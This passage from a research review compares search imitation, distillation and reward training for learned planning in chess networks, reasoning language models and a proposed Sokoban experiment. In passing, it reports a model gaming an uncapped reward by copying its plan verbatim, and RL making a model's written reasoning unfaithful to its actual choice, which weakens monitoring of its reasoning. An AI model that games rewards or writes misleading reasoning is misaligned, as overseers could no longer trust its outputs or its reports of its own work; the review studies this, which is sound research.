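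Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's landing square $t_3$, given the first move's landing square $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\,h_{t_1}+c\big).$$

Here $h_y$ stands for the activations at square $y$, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, $c$ is a learned constant, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. That baseline shows the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself, but a trained network that fails these puzzles would have been a more informative comparison.

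The selection of puzzles affected these results. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Effects were generally weaker in the other 17% of the chosen puzzles, where the single attention weight mattered less than the head's other 4,095 weights combined.

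### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since patching its square had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network.

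The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move when the landing squares formed a suitable pattern, which suggests the network reuses one mechanism at different depths. But in three-move puzzles where every move landed on a different square, no single head had a strong effect.

Neither study found that patching the opponent's replies had much direct effect, although Cruz could decode them with probes. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. This is still a notable gap, because looking ahead in chess depends on what the opponent can do.

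Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met the conditions, which included two first moves (starting lines A and B) with a probability of at least 30% each and a predictable continuation after both. Patching the third move of line B often made the first move of line A more likely, and vice versa.

So later moves in both lines can affect the choice. However, the lines need not interact inside the network. The probabilities must sum to one, so if patching lowers the score of B's first move, the probability of A's first move rises automatically. Scoring the two lines separately and comparing them only at the output might still count as a simple form of search.

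### Solutions that the network finds and then loses

Sandmann and colleagues applied the policy output to the network's intermediate layers to see which move it would choose at each one. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching and attention tests gave similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. But 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually ended up choosing a quiet move instead.

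The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which it had solved at an earlier layer but not in its final output. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously got wrong and fail 129 that it had previously got right. The network also solved about a third of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer before, so the change did more than restore lost solutions.

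When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the training target did not cause the forgetting. The network had most likely learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games and applied it to unusual positions.

A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network didn't look ahead. Miłosz and colleagues found that adding reward training improved puzzle results, with most of the gains coming from moves that already had a fair probability. The reward training may have weakened a late preference for safe moves without improving look-ahead, though nobody has checked.

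### The dispute over learned search

Jenner announced the findings on the forum LessWrong, in a post with the same title as the paper. One critic, who writes as p.b., replied that the network might only have learned multi-move patterns. It could learn that a knight move to g6 often wins when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file, and then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the mate. Such a network's choice of move would still depend on whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would impair it too. If the bishop's defence had never appeared in training, a network that relied on patterns would miss it, but one that followed the moves could find it.

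Jenner saw no sharp boundary between matching patterns and running a general algorithm. A pattern might cover one exact arrangement of pieces, all rook mates on the same file, or all rook mates, and if made broad enough it would become a general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, partly because the same attention heads seem to work across a broad range of positions.

The critic then reported an experiment in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). If Leela finds a move by seeing the mate it leads to, its value output should also forecast a win. The test used 1,895 composed problems, each with exactly one winning move. Such problems are unlike most positions from real games. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. But its forecast chance of winning averaged about 40% in the mating problems it solved, whatever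 the length of the mate, and about 30% in those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the forecast fell to almost zero even if Leela had chosen the winning move.

The critic concluded that deliberate calculation isn't a substantial part of Leela's skill, but accepted that the results would also fit a network that mostly recognises patterns and occasionally looks ahead. The paper's side replied that the problems were too hard, so Leela probably got many first moves right because they looked natural. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such lucky guesses by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve.

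The experiment is good evidence that Leela doesn't behave like a search program, which would become confident once it found a mate. It's weaker evidence against look-ahead in the policy, because the value output may not use the same information as the policy. Sandmann and colleagues later found that the two outputs can disagree. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the policy's top move.

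By the end of the exchange, both sides doubted that Leela had replaced most of its stored patterns with a general algorithm. The critic thought that clear proof would require control over the training data or much better interpretability methods. One proposal was to remove a mating pattern from the data used to train a network to predict mates, but keep it in the data used to train the network to choose moves. If the network could still predict that mate, it would probably be working through the moves that lead to it.

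### ChessBench and the choice of target

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a purer case of distillation than Leela. Its ChessBench dataset contains positions from 10 million human games. For each legal move in each position, the search engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. Transformers learned to predict these estimates without self-play or game results. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

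The researchers also compared three training targets, using smaller networks of 9 million parameters. One network learned the value of each move, another the value of the position, and a third only the move Stockfish rated best.

| Target | Puzzles solved, same games | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
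| Value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The network trained on move values did best in the first two columns of results, but it also had more training examples, because each position supplies about 30 move values and only one position value or best move. When each network was trained on 40 million examples, the ones trained on move values and position values were about equally strong. Both were still about 250 Elo points stronger than the network trained on best moves, enough to score about 80% against it.

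Ruoss and colleagues think this gap exists mainly because the best move carries less information than a value. They suspect that training on probabilities for all moves would largely close it, but didn't test this. In Hex, replacing the chosen move with visit shares gained only about 50 points.

The networks also chose moves differently in testing. The best-move network needs one query per position, while the value networks score each legal move separately, which takes about 30 queries. The position-value network evaluates the board after each move, which is effectively a one-step search. These differences in move selection could account for much of the gap. In the main tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's network gained 126 Elo points when it chose moves by value instead of policy, and AlphaZero's gained 215.

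The grandmaster rating doesn't establish look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues point out that memorisation can't explain it, because nearly every game reaches positions that were not in the training data. But good heuristics also work in new positions. Two further results are hard to interpret:

- With the number of parameters fixed, performance stopped improving at around 16 layers. The networks may not have used extra layers to look further ahead, or the deeper ones may have been too narrow.
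- A 9-million-parameter network's rating fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. A general search procedure should carry over to this game, but the evaluations it relies on might not.

Ruoss and colleagues did not test for look-ahead inside their networks. Finding it there would be better evidence about search imitation than finding it in Leela, because game results and self-play could not have produced it in their networks.

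### How close this comes to planning

Internal planning involves forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them. The evidence from Leela is strongest for acting on plans, because intervening on the network's representations of future moves changes its current move. Leela also represents several moves of the same line, which is some evidence that it has plans, but nobody has shown how it puts a line together.

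The evidence is weakest for evaluation. The piece heads suggest that Leela works out some consequences of a future move, and Cruz's results suggest that it can score two lines. But no experiment has shown Leela starting on a line, finding a refutation and dropping the line as a result, as the Sokoban network does when a route runs into an obstacle. Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but notes that it may instead examine one promising line and, if that fails, fall back on a move that looks safe.

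The choice of puzzles limits how widely these findings apply. Jenner's impression was that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The puzzles are also unsuitable for comparing Leela with another network, because the filters kept only puzzles that Leela solved. A network trained on reward might look ahead equally well in positions that Leela gets wrong.

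No one appears to have examined a chess network trained on reward alone in the same way. The chess research that Sandmann and colleagues review covers networks trained on search results, Stockfish's evaluations and move sequences. The nearest candidate is probably Ota and colleagues' KLENT network for Gardner Chess, which learned without search. Researchers could patch its activations at individual squares and probe it for future moves. But it has no attention heads, so they would need another way to trace how information about a later move reaches the first.

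## Language models: copied reasoning against reward

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often thousands of words, before they answer. Developers train them by having them copy a stronger model's working or by rewarding correct answers. This choice resembles the one between search imitation and reward in games, except that copied working contains much more than a chess network's training target does.

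### How the two kinds of training work

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes solutions to many problems, and another model (the student) learns to predict them one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. For a problem $x$ with solution $y$, the student's loss is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so the student learns something from every token the teacher wrote.

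Reinforcement learning (RL) on checked answers doesn't need solutions to copy. The model writes its own, and a program checks the final answer. GRPO, the method that barely learned 9×9 Go in Ota and colleagues' experiment, samples a group of solutions to one problem and scores each of them:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

In the simplest case, the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, those four each get a score of about +1.73 and the rest get about −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same score, so training also reinforces any mistaken steps in a solution that reached the correct answer. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

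*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained by RL alone after ordinary pretraining on text. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's main model, R1, first learned from a few thousand written examples, then went through RL, more supervised training and a second round of RL.

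Other developers also combine the methods. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was trained with both supervised learning and RL. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was not trained with RL, but it learned from a larger model that was. Reward therefore often influences a distilled model indirectly, through the larger model, as it influences the policy of an AlphaZero-style network through the search.

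### Conclusions, traces and reward on one puzzle

Visit shares give a chess network only the conclusion of a search, while a reasoning trace also gives a language model the steps, including the mistakes. So for language models there are three training signals to compare: conclusions, traces and reward.

The number puzzle Countdown, in which the player must combine all the given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, shows the difference. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses the example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search program begins with 2 × 5 = 10, but it must still use the 3, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. The program then backs up and tries other pairs until it succeeds.

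| Signal | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Trace | 2 × 5 = 10, which leads only to 13 and 7; back up; 2 × 3 = 6, which leads only to 11 and 1; back up; 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Reward | 1 for any valid route to 10, otherwise 0 |

A model trained to copy only the conclusion isn't shown why 2 × 5 fails, so it must avoid that move by using a heuristic or by working out the consequences internally. A model trained to copy the trace can write out the move and then undo it. Training with reward doesn't prescribe a method. It would also reward 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 + 2 = 10, a route that training on the copied solution would make less likely.

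In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two identical models of 250 million parameters from scratch, for the same number of steps, on puzzles with four numbers. One copied correct solutions to 500,000 puzzles. The other copied traces (records) of 12 simple search methods working on the same number of puzzles, although only 57% of those searches had succeeded. The model trained on traces solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions.

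However, the trace model wrote far more text per puzzle, so it used more computation. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) equalized test-time compute by letting the solution model make many attempts and counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. The solution model then did better on Countdown, while the trace model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Sudoku needs a deeper search. Its traces were also better, since the program that wrote them solved 98% of puzzles, compared with 57% for Countdown. The many-attempts method only works where answers are easy to check, as they are in both games.

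Qin and colleagues also trained a Countdown model on traces with one step of the search left out. It did about as well as the solution model, so it could apparently do the missing step without writing it down. They concluded that full traces can discourage unwritten reasoning. If so, a model that writes out a lot of search might plan less in its activations than one trained on solutions, but they didn't check this with probes.

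They then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, on puzzles the models had already seen. The trace model's success rate rose to nearly 70%, well above that of the program it had copied. The solution model solved just over 40% of puzzles at the first attempt, but extra attempts no longer helped much. Before GRPO, it could already solve all of that 40% within 64 attempts. This is similar to the chess result of Miłosz and colleagues, where reward mostly promoted moves that already had a fair probability.

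Gandhi and colleagues also rewarded their trace model for correct answers. It then solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the 12 search methods had solved, so reward can help a model solve problems beyond the examples it copied. Neither study included a model trained on reward alone.

### Chess moves, lines and written searches

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) is the study most closely linked to the chess networks. It trained copies of a general language model with 7 billion parameters on different kinds of chess data, with 15 million tokens for each copy, and then used RL on 8,000 problems. One dataset gave only the best move. Another gave the best line, four to six half-moves long, with an evaluation at the end. A third described a tree search in English.

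Training on best moves and best lines worked well, while training on written searches did harm. This seems to contradict Gandhi and colleagues, but the written searches were full of stock phrases. After brief training on each dataset, a small model predicted 71% of the written-search tokens almost with certainty, compared with 29% for best moves and 24% for best lines. The written searches therefore contained much less information about chess per token.

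In larger runs, the best-move and best-line models played about equally well after RL. The best-line model's written reasoning usually agreed with its chosen move, but RL made the best-move model's reasoning less faithful, and that model often played a good move that didn't follow from what it had written. Another language model judged the agreement, so the measure is imperfect. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the best-move model may have settled on a move internally and then tried to justify it. Probing the model for its chosen move before it starts writing could test this.

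### The same base model with each kind of training

DeepSeek made the best-known comparison of distillation and RL. It started both times from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. These are the percentages of problems each version solved with a single attempt:

| Test | RL | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
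| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The RL run lasted over 10,000 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 solutions per problem, so the model wrote more than 5 million solutions. The distilled model went through 800,000 examples two or three times and had no RL.

The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000, excluding pretraining. A developer who already has a teacher can ignore this, but it matters for judging which signal produces more learning for a given amount of compute. The teacher also had about 20 times as many parameters as the student, so the traces carried knowledge from a much larger model. In Expert Iteration, by contrast, the expert was a search guided by the learner's own network.

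Other comparisons give very different gaps. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that Mistral averaged 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 with RL on a 24-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's averages were 71.55 with distillation and 58.45 with RL. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used the same base model as DeepSeek and found that distillation on only 920 examples, all R1's solutions to old AIME problems, could beat RL.

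*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) mostly found the opposite. It gave each base model the same questions and prompts for both kinds of training, and only one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved more with distillation than with RL. However, distillation made a single pass through the data, and the team's own RL runs used models of at most 3 billion parameters. Matching the questions also leaves the compute and the teacher's knowledge unmatched. As with the board games, which method wins seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

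### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. When the student later works alone and makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, it has to continue from a situation it has rarely seen. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the solution. The teacher then gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point, and training reduces the difference, often measured as

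$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $y$ the student's own solution. If the student begins the small Countdown puzzle with 2 × 5, for example, the teacher can show it how to recover.

On-policy distillation resembles Expert Iteration, in which the learner produces the positions and the expert labels them, so it matches the games comparison better than copying finished traces does. Like RL, it trains on the model's own attempts. The main difference is that distillation gives feedback on every token, while RL gives it only on the result.

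The two methods also need similar amounts of computation per update. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) counts two forward passes and one backward pass for each. RL with GRPO runs the model and a reference copy, while on-policy distillation runs the model and the teacher. The paper also reports a test of a hybrid of the two methods, with a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had been trained with RL. After the early stage, the hybrid took less time per step than RL because the student had learned the teacher's shorter style of reasoning.

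The larger saving may come from needing fewer updates. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, on-policy self-distillation needs 10 to 100 times less compute than RL to reach similar reasoning ability. In self-distillation, the model is its own teacher, typically with extra information such as a correct solution. Comparing self-distillation with RL would therefore remove the larger teacher that confounds DeepSeek's experiment. But these studies measured performance and compute, so they don't show whether feedback on every token changes how a model plans.

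### Accuracy and success over many attempts

Most of these results are for a single attempt. Researchers also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@256 of about 99%. Training that raises that 2% to 90% makes the model far more useful but hardly changes what it can solve given enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared distilled and RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the base model. The distilled version scored well above the base model at every number of attempts tested. The paper concluded that the base model's abilities limit what RL can achieve, but the distilled and RL-trained versions had different training data. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tried to separate a teacher's style of reasoning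 from its knowledge. Learning the style alone raised the student's accuracy but didn't widen the range of problems it could solve. That range grew only when the teacher supplied new knowledge.

A high pass@k doesn't show that a model plans either. A model could reach it by making varied guesses, and a model that plans well might make nearly the same attempt every time.

### Written backtracking

Written reasoning seems to offer a more direct view of how a model searches. During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. *ReJump* (2025) compared a model distilled from R1 with QwQ-32B, which it treats as trained by RL, and found more exploration and checking in QwQ-32B's text. *ReJump* warns that the comparison isn't strictly controlled. QwQ-32B also had supervised training before RL, so it isn't a pure case of reward training.

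Models can also learn to write plans because training rewards them for it. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to list sub-questions before looking anything up. The reward included a bonus for reasoning that matched the list. When one version left the bonus uncapped, the model began copying its plan word for word into its reasoning. This made the text look more planned, but training collapsed and the model got worse at the task.

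RL alone failed to teach this behaviour to several models, but it worked in every model tested when supervised training came first. Qian and colleagues got the best training examples from a small model that had learned to plan through RL. With the number of examples and everything else fixed, models trained on these scored 1.4 points higher on average than models trained on examples from a 72-billion-parameter teacher. A larger teacher therefore doesn't always produce better training examples, although Qian and colleagues measured answers to questions, not internal planning.

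### Looking inside the models

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compared the internal activations of distilled and RL-trained models. It identified activation directions for different kinds of reasoning step and added them to the base model at suitable moments. Adding them reproduced much more of the improvement from RL than from distillation, although the distilled and RL-trained models had similar benchmark scores.

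In the paper's interpretation, RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also changes the abilities themselves. This fits the pass@k results. But the models came from different developers and were trained on different data, and finding a direction for a kind of reasoning step doesn't show that the model represents a plan.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did look for plans. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes one move at a time. They then trained two small decoders to predict the model's next ten moves, one from activations recorded just before it began to reason and the other from activations recorded just after it finished.

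| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Cells of the maze identified correctly (separate probe) | about 75% | about 60% |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time. For sequences of up to four moves, the decoder did better after reasoning, but for longer ones it did better before reasoning. It got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the maze as a whole towards the next move.

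However, the evidence for long plans is weak. Paths through a maze often repeat the same move, so a decoder that detected only the goal's rough direction would beat random guessing. The team also swapped in activations from mazes where the agent or goal was in a different place. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where the decoders read the plans had no effect, and the model's choice changed only when they altered all layers at once, so the decoded information may not control the moves. GPT-OSS-20B had been through both kinds of training, and the study had no distilled or RL-only version for comparison.

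### What a result from games could inform

A controlled result from games could help developers decide how much copying to do before RL. If networks kept the planning method they first copied even after long RL training, developers would have reason to choose the early examples very carefully. If both kinds of training led to the same method, developers could choose between them mainly on cost.

An experiment that trained game networks on conclusions, traces and reward could also help developers choose between full traces and shorter ones. Developers shorten reasoning to save compute, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that a model may then do some of the missing work internally. The experiment could measure how much planning moves out of the text, which would matter to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

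Pretraining limits how far results from games would transfer to language models. Game networks usually start from random weights, while a language model has already been trained on many worked solutions, corrections and plans written by people. RL may only need to make the model use these methods more often. Showing that reward can build planning from nothing in a game therefore wouldn't show what it does in a language model. RL might also strengthen planning that a language model already has, even if it failed to build planning in a game.

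DeepSeek used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning models and so couldn't have copied their traces. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The improvement evidently didn't require copied machine reasoning, but the model had still learned from human mathematics.

Search targets are also harder to produce for text. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a failed attempt to improve a model by repeated AlphaZero-style tree search. There were far too many possible continuations, and limiting them left the search stuck on poor solutions. The team also struggled to train a value model good enough to guide the search. Developers use a teacher model's traces instead, and those traces contain patterns from the teacher's own pretraining.

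Chess can be used to study the effect of pretraining separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) first trained a model on human games, which the researchers could select by the players' strength and the games' length, and then on reasoning traces written entirely in chess moves. Researchers could compare imitation with reward on such a model and on a copy with random starting weights, which would show how much the human games change the result.

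## What the cases leave uncontrolled, and a design that would control it

The table below shows what the main game studies kept fixed and whether they tested for planning. *Resource-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Board Games* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for the five board games.

| | Anthony and colleagues | Hamrick and colleagues | Ota and colleagues | Bush and colleagues | Jenner and colleagues |
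|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 9×9 Hex | Eight tasks, including Sokoban and Go | Five board games | 8×8 Sokoban | Chess puzzles |
| Training | Search imitation and policy gradient | One-step and deep search targets | Search imitation and reward | Reward | Search imitation, plus game results |
| Architecture | Same for both | Same within each task | Same body, different outputs | One DRC | One transformer |
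| Compute | Equal network evaluations, playouts not counted | Equal learning steps, unequal search | Equal simulator evaluations | No comparison | No comparison |
| Training positions | Different for each method | Different for each version | 32 times as many for reward methods | From the network's own play | From searches guided by an earlier network |
| Starting weights | Shared, already trained on search | Random | Random | Random | Fine-tuned before testing |
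| Search at evaluation | No | Only in full MuZero | Not in the main tests | No | No |
| Test for planning inside the network | No | No | No | Yes | Look-ahead only |

No column has both two kinds of training and a test for planning.

The Sokoban version of MuZero may not be a good match for the DRC, even though Hamrick and colleagues built its dynamics function from a DRC with three layers and one tick. MuZero doesn't run that function when it plays without search, so a researcher who probed only the parts that choose its moves in that setting would miss the DRC.

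### A proposed experiment

The design described here is a proposal, built mostly from parts of published studies.

Each arm, or version of the training, would use the three-layer, three-tick DRC that Bush and colleagues studied, with the same 900,000 levels, the same rewards and random starting weights. At evaluation, every network would choose its moves without search.

All the networks would have the same three outputs: a policy, a value for the position and a value for each move. Every arm would train the two value outputs on returns in the same way, so only the policy update would differ. If only some arms learned to predict the result of each move, they might develop look-ahead because of that task and not because of their policy update.

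If the policy and value outputs share layers, returns would shape those layers even in arms that imitate search. To test how much this matters, researchers could repeat the search arm while blocking the value outputs' gradients from reaching the shared layers. The network would then have to learn any look-ahead from its policy targets, although the search that produces those targets would still rely on value estimates learned from returns.

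Because the DRC has a memory, the search has to keep track of it. To examine "push left, then go up", the program has to copy the memory, feed in the imagined board after each move, and store the updated memory with that position in the tree. After a real move, the agent should continue from the memory it had before the search. Otherwise it would get extra ticks that the other arms don't.

### Three choices to vary separately

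AlphaZero-style training and an ordinary policy gradient differ in several ways at once. The proposal separates three of them:

- The values of moves can come from a deep search, from a one-step estimate (the network's value output for each move), or from the return of the game the agent played.
- The update can train the network towards a full target distribution or apply a policy gradient.
- Either the network or a search can choose the moves during training.

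This gives 12 combinations, but not all of them make sense. The table shows the possible updates, whoever chooses the moves.

| Source of values | Full target | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Deep search | Search-distilled target | Soemers and colleagues' update, with search values for every move |
| One-step estimate | KLENT | The same update, with the network's own values |
| Sampled return | Undefined | Ordinary policy gradient |

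A sampled return can't produce a full target because it gives no information about moves the agent didn't make. KLENT instead learns a value for every move from many returns, so it belongs in the one-step row.

The one-step and ordinary policy-gradient arms are partly redundant. If the network's move values are correct, both give the same update on average, but the one-step update is less noisy. Researchers with a small budget could drop the one-step arm.

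Experimenters could also compute one-step values by trying each move in a simulator and evaluating the resulting position. This would take more queries and give the arm access to the rules, but the values would be no better once the move-value output is accurate. Hamrick and colleagues note that a network with a move-value output could in principle replace the model in their One-Step version.

If a search samples its simulated moves from the policy network, its visit shares roughly reproduce the network's existing probabilities, so the network has nothing to learn from them. Hamrick and colleagues left out a version of MuZero for this reason.

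The two full-target arms should use the same formula so that they differ only in the source of their values. For example, KLENT's formula could take the search's values as input. Another arm could use ordinary visit shares to check whether this substitution changes the result.

KLENT's settings would need adjusting for Sokoban. Ota and colleagues chose them for games with returns between −1 and 1, while a solved Sokoban level is worth up to 14 points. With these settings, a difference of 1 in value multiplies the odds of choosing the better move by about 2,200. Since pushing a box onto a target earns 1 point immediately, the policy could become almost deterministic before the network had learned which pushes ruin a level. Scaling the returns down would prevent this.

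The five defined updates, each with two ways of choosing moves, make ten arms.

### When search chooses the moves

Letting search choose the moves creates a problem for arms that learn from returns. Suppose the search plays a move 70% of the time, but the network would play it only 20%. The standard policy gradient requires moves sampled from the network, so training has to reduce the weight of that example to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The returns also reflect the search's later moves, which may rescue positions that the network would lose.

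The training method that Bush and colleagues used includes a correction for this, called V-trace, and Ota and colleagues suggest another, Retrace, for KLENT. Neither is perfect, so a poor result in these arms could come from the correction rather than the positions.

Varying both the moves and the targets is worth the effort because the effect of search-chosen moves can depend on the targets. Hamrick and colleagues found no statistically clear interaction between the two across all eight tasks, but in Sokoban, search-chosen moves helped only when the targets came from deep search. An experiment that varied only one of these choices could reach the wrong conclusion about its effect.

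### Equal positions, compute or skill

Suppose each arm gets 250 million network queries to collect its training data. The reward-trained arm uses about one query per move, so it collects about 250 million positions. A search arm that runs 25 simulations per move, the setting Hamrick and colleagues used for Sokoban, collects only about 10 million.

That difference matters because planning took tens of millions of steps to develop in the reward-trained DRCs. If a search-trained network showed no planning after 10 million positions, the reason might be that it was trained on too few.

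Updating the network also takes compute, which a count of queries leaves out. If a query takes 1 unit, a training pass takes about 3, because it runs the network forwards and then does about twice as much work backwards. A searched position then takes 25 + 3 = 28 units, and a reward-trained position takes 1 + 3 = 4. The reward arm uses 250 million × 4 = 1 billion units. With the same compute, a search arm can train on 1 billion ÷ 28, or about 36 million, positions.

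| What researchers match | Search positions | Reward positions | Search compute | Reward compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network queries | 10 million | 250 million | 0.28 billion units | 1 billion units |
| Total compute | 36 million | 250 million | 1 billion units | 1 billion units |
| Positions | 250 million | 250 million | 7 billion units | 1 billion units |

These figures assume that the network trains on each position once. Training on each searched position four times would take 25 + 12 = 37 units, which allows about 27 million positions but 108 million training passes. With eight simulations and one training pass, a position would take 11 units and the search arm would get 91 million positions, though the targets may be worse. In Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban tests, the rank correlation between the number of simulations in training and the strength of the policy without search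 was 0.87.

The search arm could produce more planning than the reward arm when both train on the same number of positions, but less when both use the same amount of compute. Matching positions is the better test of the training signal itself, because it shows whether the signal produces more planning from the same number of examples, but it gives the search arm seven times as much compute. Matching compute shows which method produces more planning for the compute used, which matters to a developer choosing between them.

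Neither comparison separates planning from skill. Suppose a search-trained network solves 95% of levels and a reward-trained one solves 80%. If the search-trained network also has clearer plans, the search targets may have encouraged planning, or any network that solves 95% of levels may need to plan.

Researchers should therefore save copies of each network throughout training and also compare copies with the same solve rate, such as 90%. If some arms never reach 90%, researchers could use the highest rate that all arms reach. They should match solve rates on easy and hard levels separately, because two networks can have the same overall rate while solving different kinds of level.

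Matching networks by skill also removes some of the effect that the experiment is meant to measure, if search targets improve play by encouraging planning. Researchers should therefore report all three comparisons. A difference that appears with equal positions but disappears at equal skill would suggest that one arm learned the same method faster.

Running all ten arms on 250 million positions would take 52 times as much compute as training one network on reward, before any repeats. Seven of the arms use search for targets, moves or both, and take 7 billion units each. The other three take 1 billion each. The five arms in which the network chooses its own moves would together take only 17 times as much compute as one reward-trained network, so they are a sensible place to start.

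### Ruling out other explanations

One control is to train two networks on the same positions. Researchers could record every position that the reward-trained network visited, run a search from each, and train a new network on the results. If the new network planned no better than the reward-trained one, but the original search-trained network did plan better, the original network's advantage probably came from the positions it was trained on. The reverse test is to train a network by policy gradient on the search arm's games, with one of the corrections described above.

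The design also needs untrained networks. In a three-layer, three-tick DRC, information passes through nine rounds of 3×3 convolutions before each move, and each round can carry it one square further. Squares on an 8×8 board are at most seven rows and seven columns apart, so even with random weights, the memory for one square can contain information about the whole board. A probe might extract some of the future route from that memory even though the network has learned nothing, which makes an untrained DRC a stricter baseline than the contents of one square.

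Repeating the main arms with a feed-forward network would test whether the result depends on the DRC's design. The 24-block ResNet from Bush and colleagues is a good choice because it shows some evidence of planning after reward training. Guez and colleagues point out that a network like this can't store partly finished plans from one move to the next. If search targets helped the ResNet but not the DRC, this difference in memory might be the reason.

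Each arm also needs several training runs from different random initial weights. Hamrick and colleagues trained ten copies of the MuZero version that searched only during training, and these solved between 77% and 88% of Sokoban levels without search. A ten-point difference between two single networks could therefore be due to chance. The spread in Bush and colleagues' main intervention results doesn't measure variation between training runs, because it comes from five probes of one network.

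Unequal tuning could also produce a false difference. Ota and colleagues based their settings for PPO and DQN on a standard software library but explored KLENT's more widely. A fair experiment would give every arm the same number of tuning runs. Researchers should choose the settings by solve rate on separate levels, since choosing them by probe score would favour whichever arm happened to produce a high one.

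### What the simulator adds

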